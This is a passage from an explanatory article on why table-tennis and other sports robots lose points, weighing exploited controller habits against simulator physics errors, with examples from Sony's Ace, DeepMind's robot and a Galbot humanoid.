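The best evidence of a weakness comes from Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both won and lost against Ace. In comments reported by Dunham (2026), Takenaka said that when a serve had complex spin, Ace's return did too. When Takenaka used a simple "knuckle" serve, Ace returned a simpler ball, which was easier to attack on the next shot. Takenaka thought this was the main reason for the win.

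One would expect this kind of weakness from training on single shots. A plain return that lands on the table can earn a good reward even if it gives the opponent an easy attack, because the practice episode ends before the attack. But one player's account of a win doesn't show that the serve works reliably. Testing it would take a series of matches in which several players used knuckle serves in some games and avoided them in others.

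Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Dunham that professionals are very good at finding an opponent's weaknesses and that Sony is working on this. Some people have had much more practice against Ace than others, including Yamato Kawamata, a coach who has played it since late 2023, and Miyu Sasaki, who has returned for several matches. Results from such players over many sessions with an unchanged Ace would be better evidence about its robustness than another win against a newcomer.

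Contests between robots could eventually provide more persistent opponents. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that twelve teams entered the first table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. A team with access to a rival's controller could train against it in simulation, as researchers have done with Pong players and Go programs.

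### Is the opponent or the physics to blame?

When a robot loses a point, the opponent may have found a bad habit in its controller, or the real ball may have behaved differently from the simulated one. Air resistance shows how a small modeling error can matter. In the physics model that Dürr and colleagues used, it slows the ball at a rate of

$$a = \frac{c_d\,\rho\,\pi r^2 v^2}{2m}$$

where *v* is the ball's speed, *r* its radius (2 centimeters), *m* its mass (2.7 grams), ρ the density of the air and *c*_d a constant that describes how strongly the air resists the ball. At 20 meters per second, *a* is about 62 meters per second squared, more than six times the acceleration of gravity. If the model gets this wrong by 10 percent, its prediction will be off by about 7 centimeters after 0.15 seconds of flight, enough to put a shot aimed near the end of the table off it.

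Sony's simulator overestimated air resistance at high speeds, so shots that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The engineers found the error only when stronger opponents led to harder smashes.

Engineers often prepare a controller for such errors by adding random variation to the simulator. Dürr and colleagues added noise and delays to the simulated sensors, dropped some readings, and slightly changed the ball's motion after each bounce. When they replayed shots from real matches, networks trained with either no sensor noise or too much of it returned fewer balls on average. Gavin and colleagues did not vary the physics of their drones, and they warn that errors in a drone's assumed mass or motor limits could make it fly worse.

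Researchers can separate the two causes by recreating the opponent's moves in the simulator. If the controller fails there too, the problem lies in what it learned. If it fails only on the robot, the problem lies in the simulator or the hardware. The drone failed against a hovering target in simulation, so that failure came from what it had learned. Sony's overlong smashes are a physics problem, because the same shots landed on the simulated table.

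Other failures have both causes. DeepMind's robot had a hardware problem that kept it from measuring underspin well, and players could choose to use underspin. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes a humanoid robot's fall at an exhibition in August 2026. After the tennis player Zheng Jie hit it a high, looping ball, the robot moved from side to side, lost its balance and fell on its back, then got up within seconds. The fall resulted from both Zheng's shot and the robot's failure to keep its balance.

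Opponents can therefore exploit a robot's physical weaknesses. Random variation in training prepares a robot for chance errors, but an opponent can keep choosing the shots that the simulator models worst. Testing in the simulator may not reveal these shots, because the simulator contains the same errors. Someone has to play against the real robot to find them, as Sony's engineers discovered. Guilherme Maeda, who evaluates Ace's performance, told Sony AI that new opponents sometimes "reveal flaws that weren't visible before".
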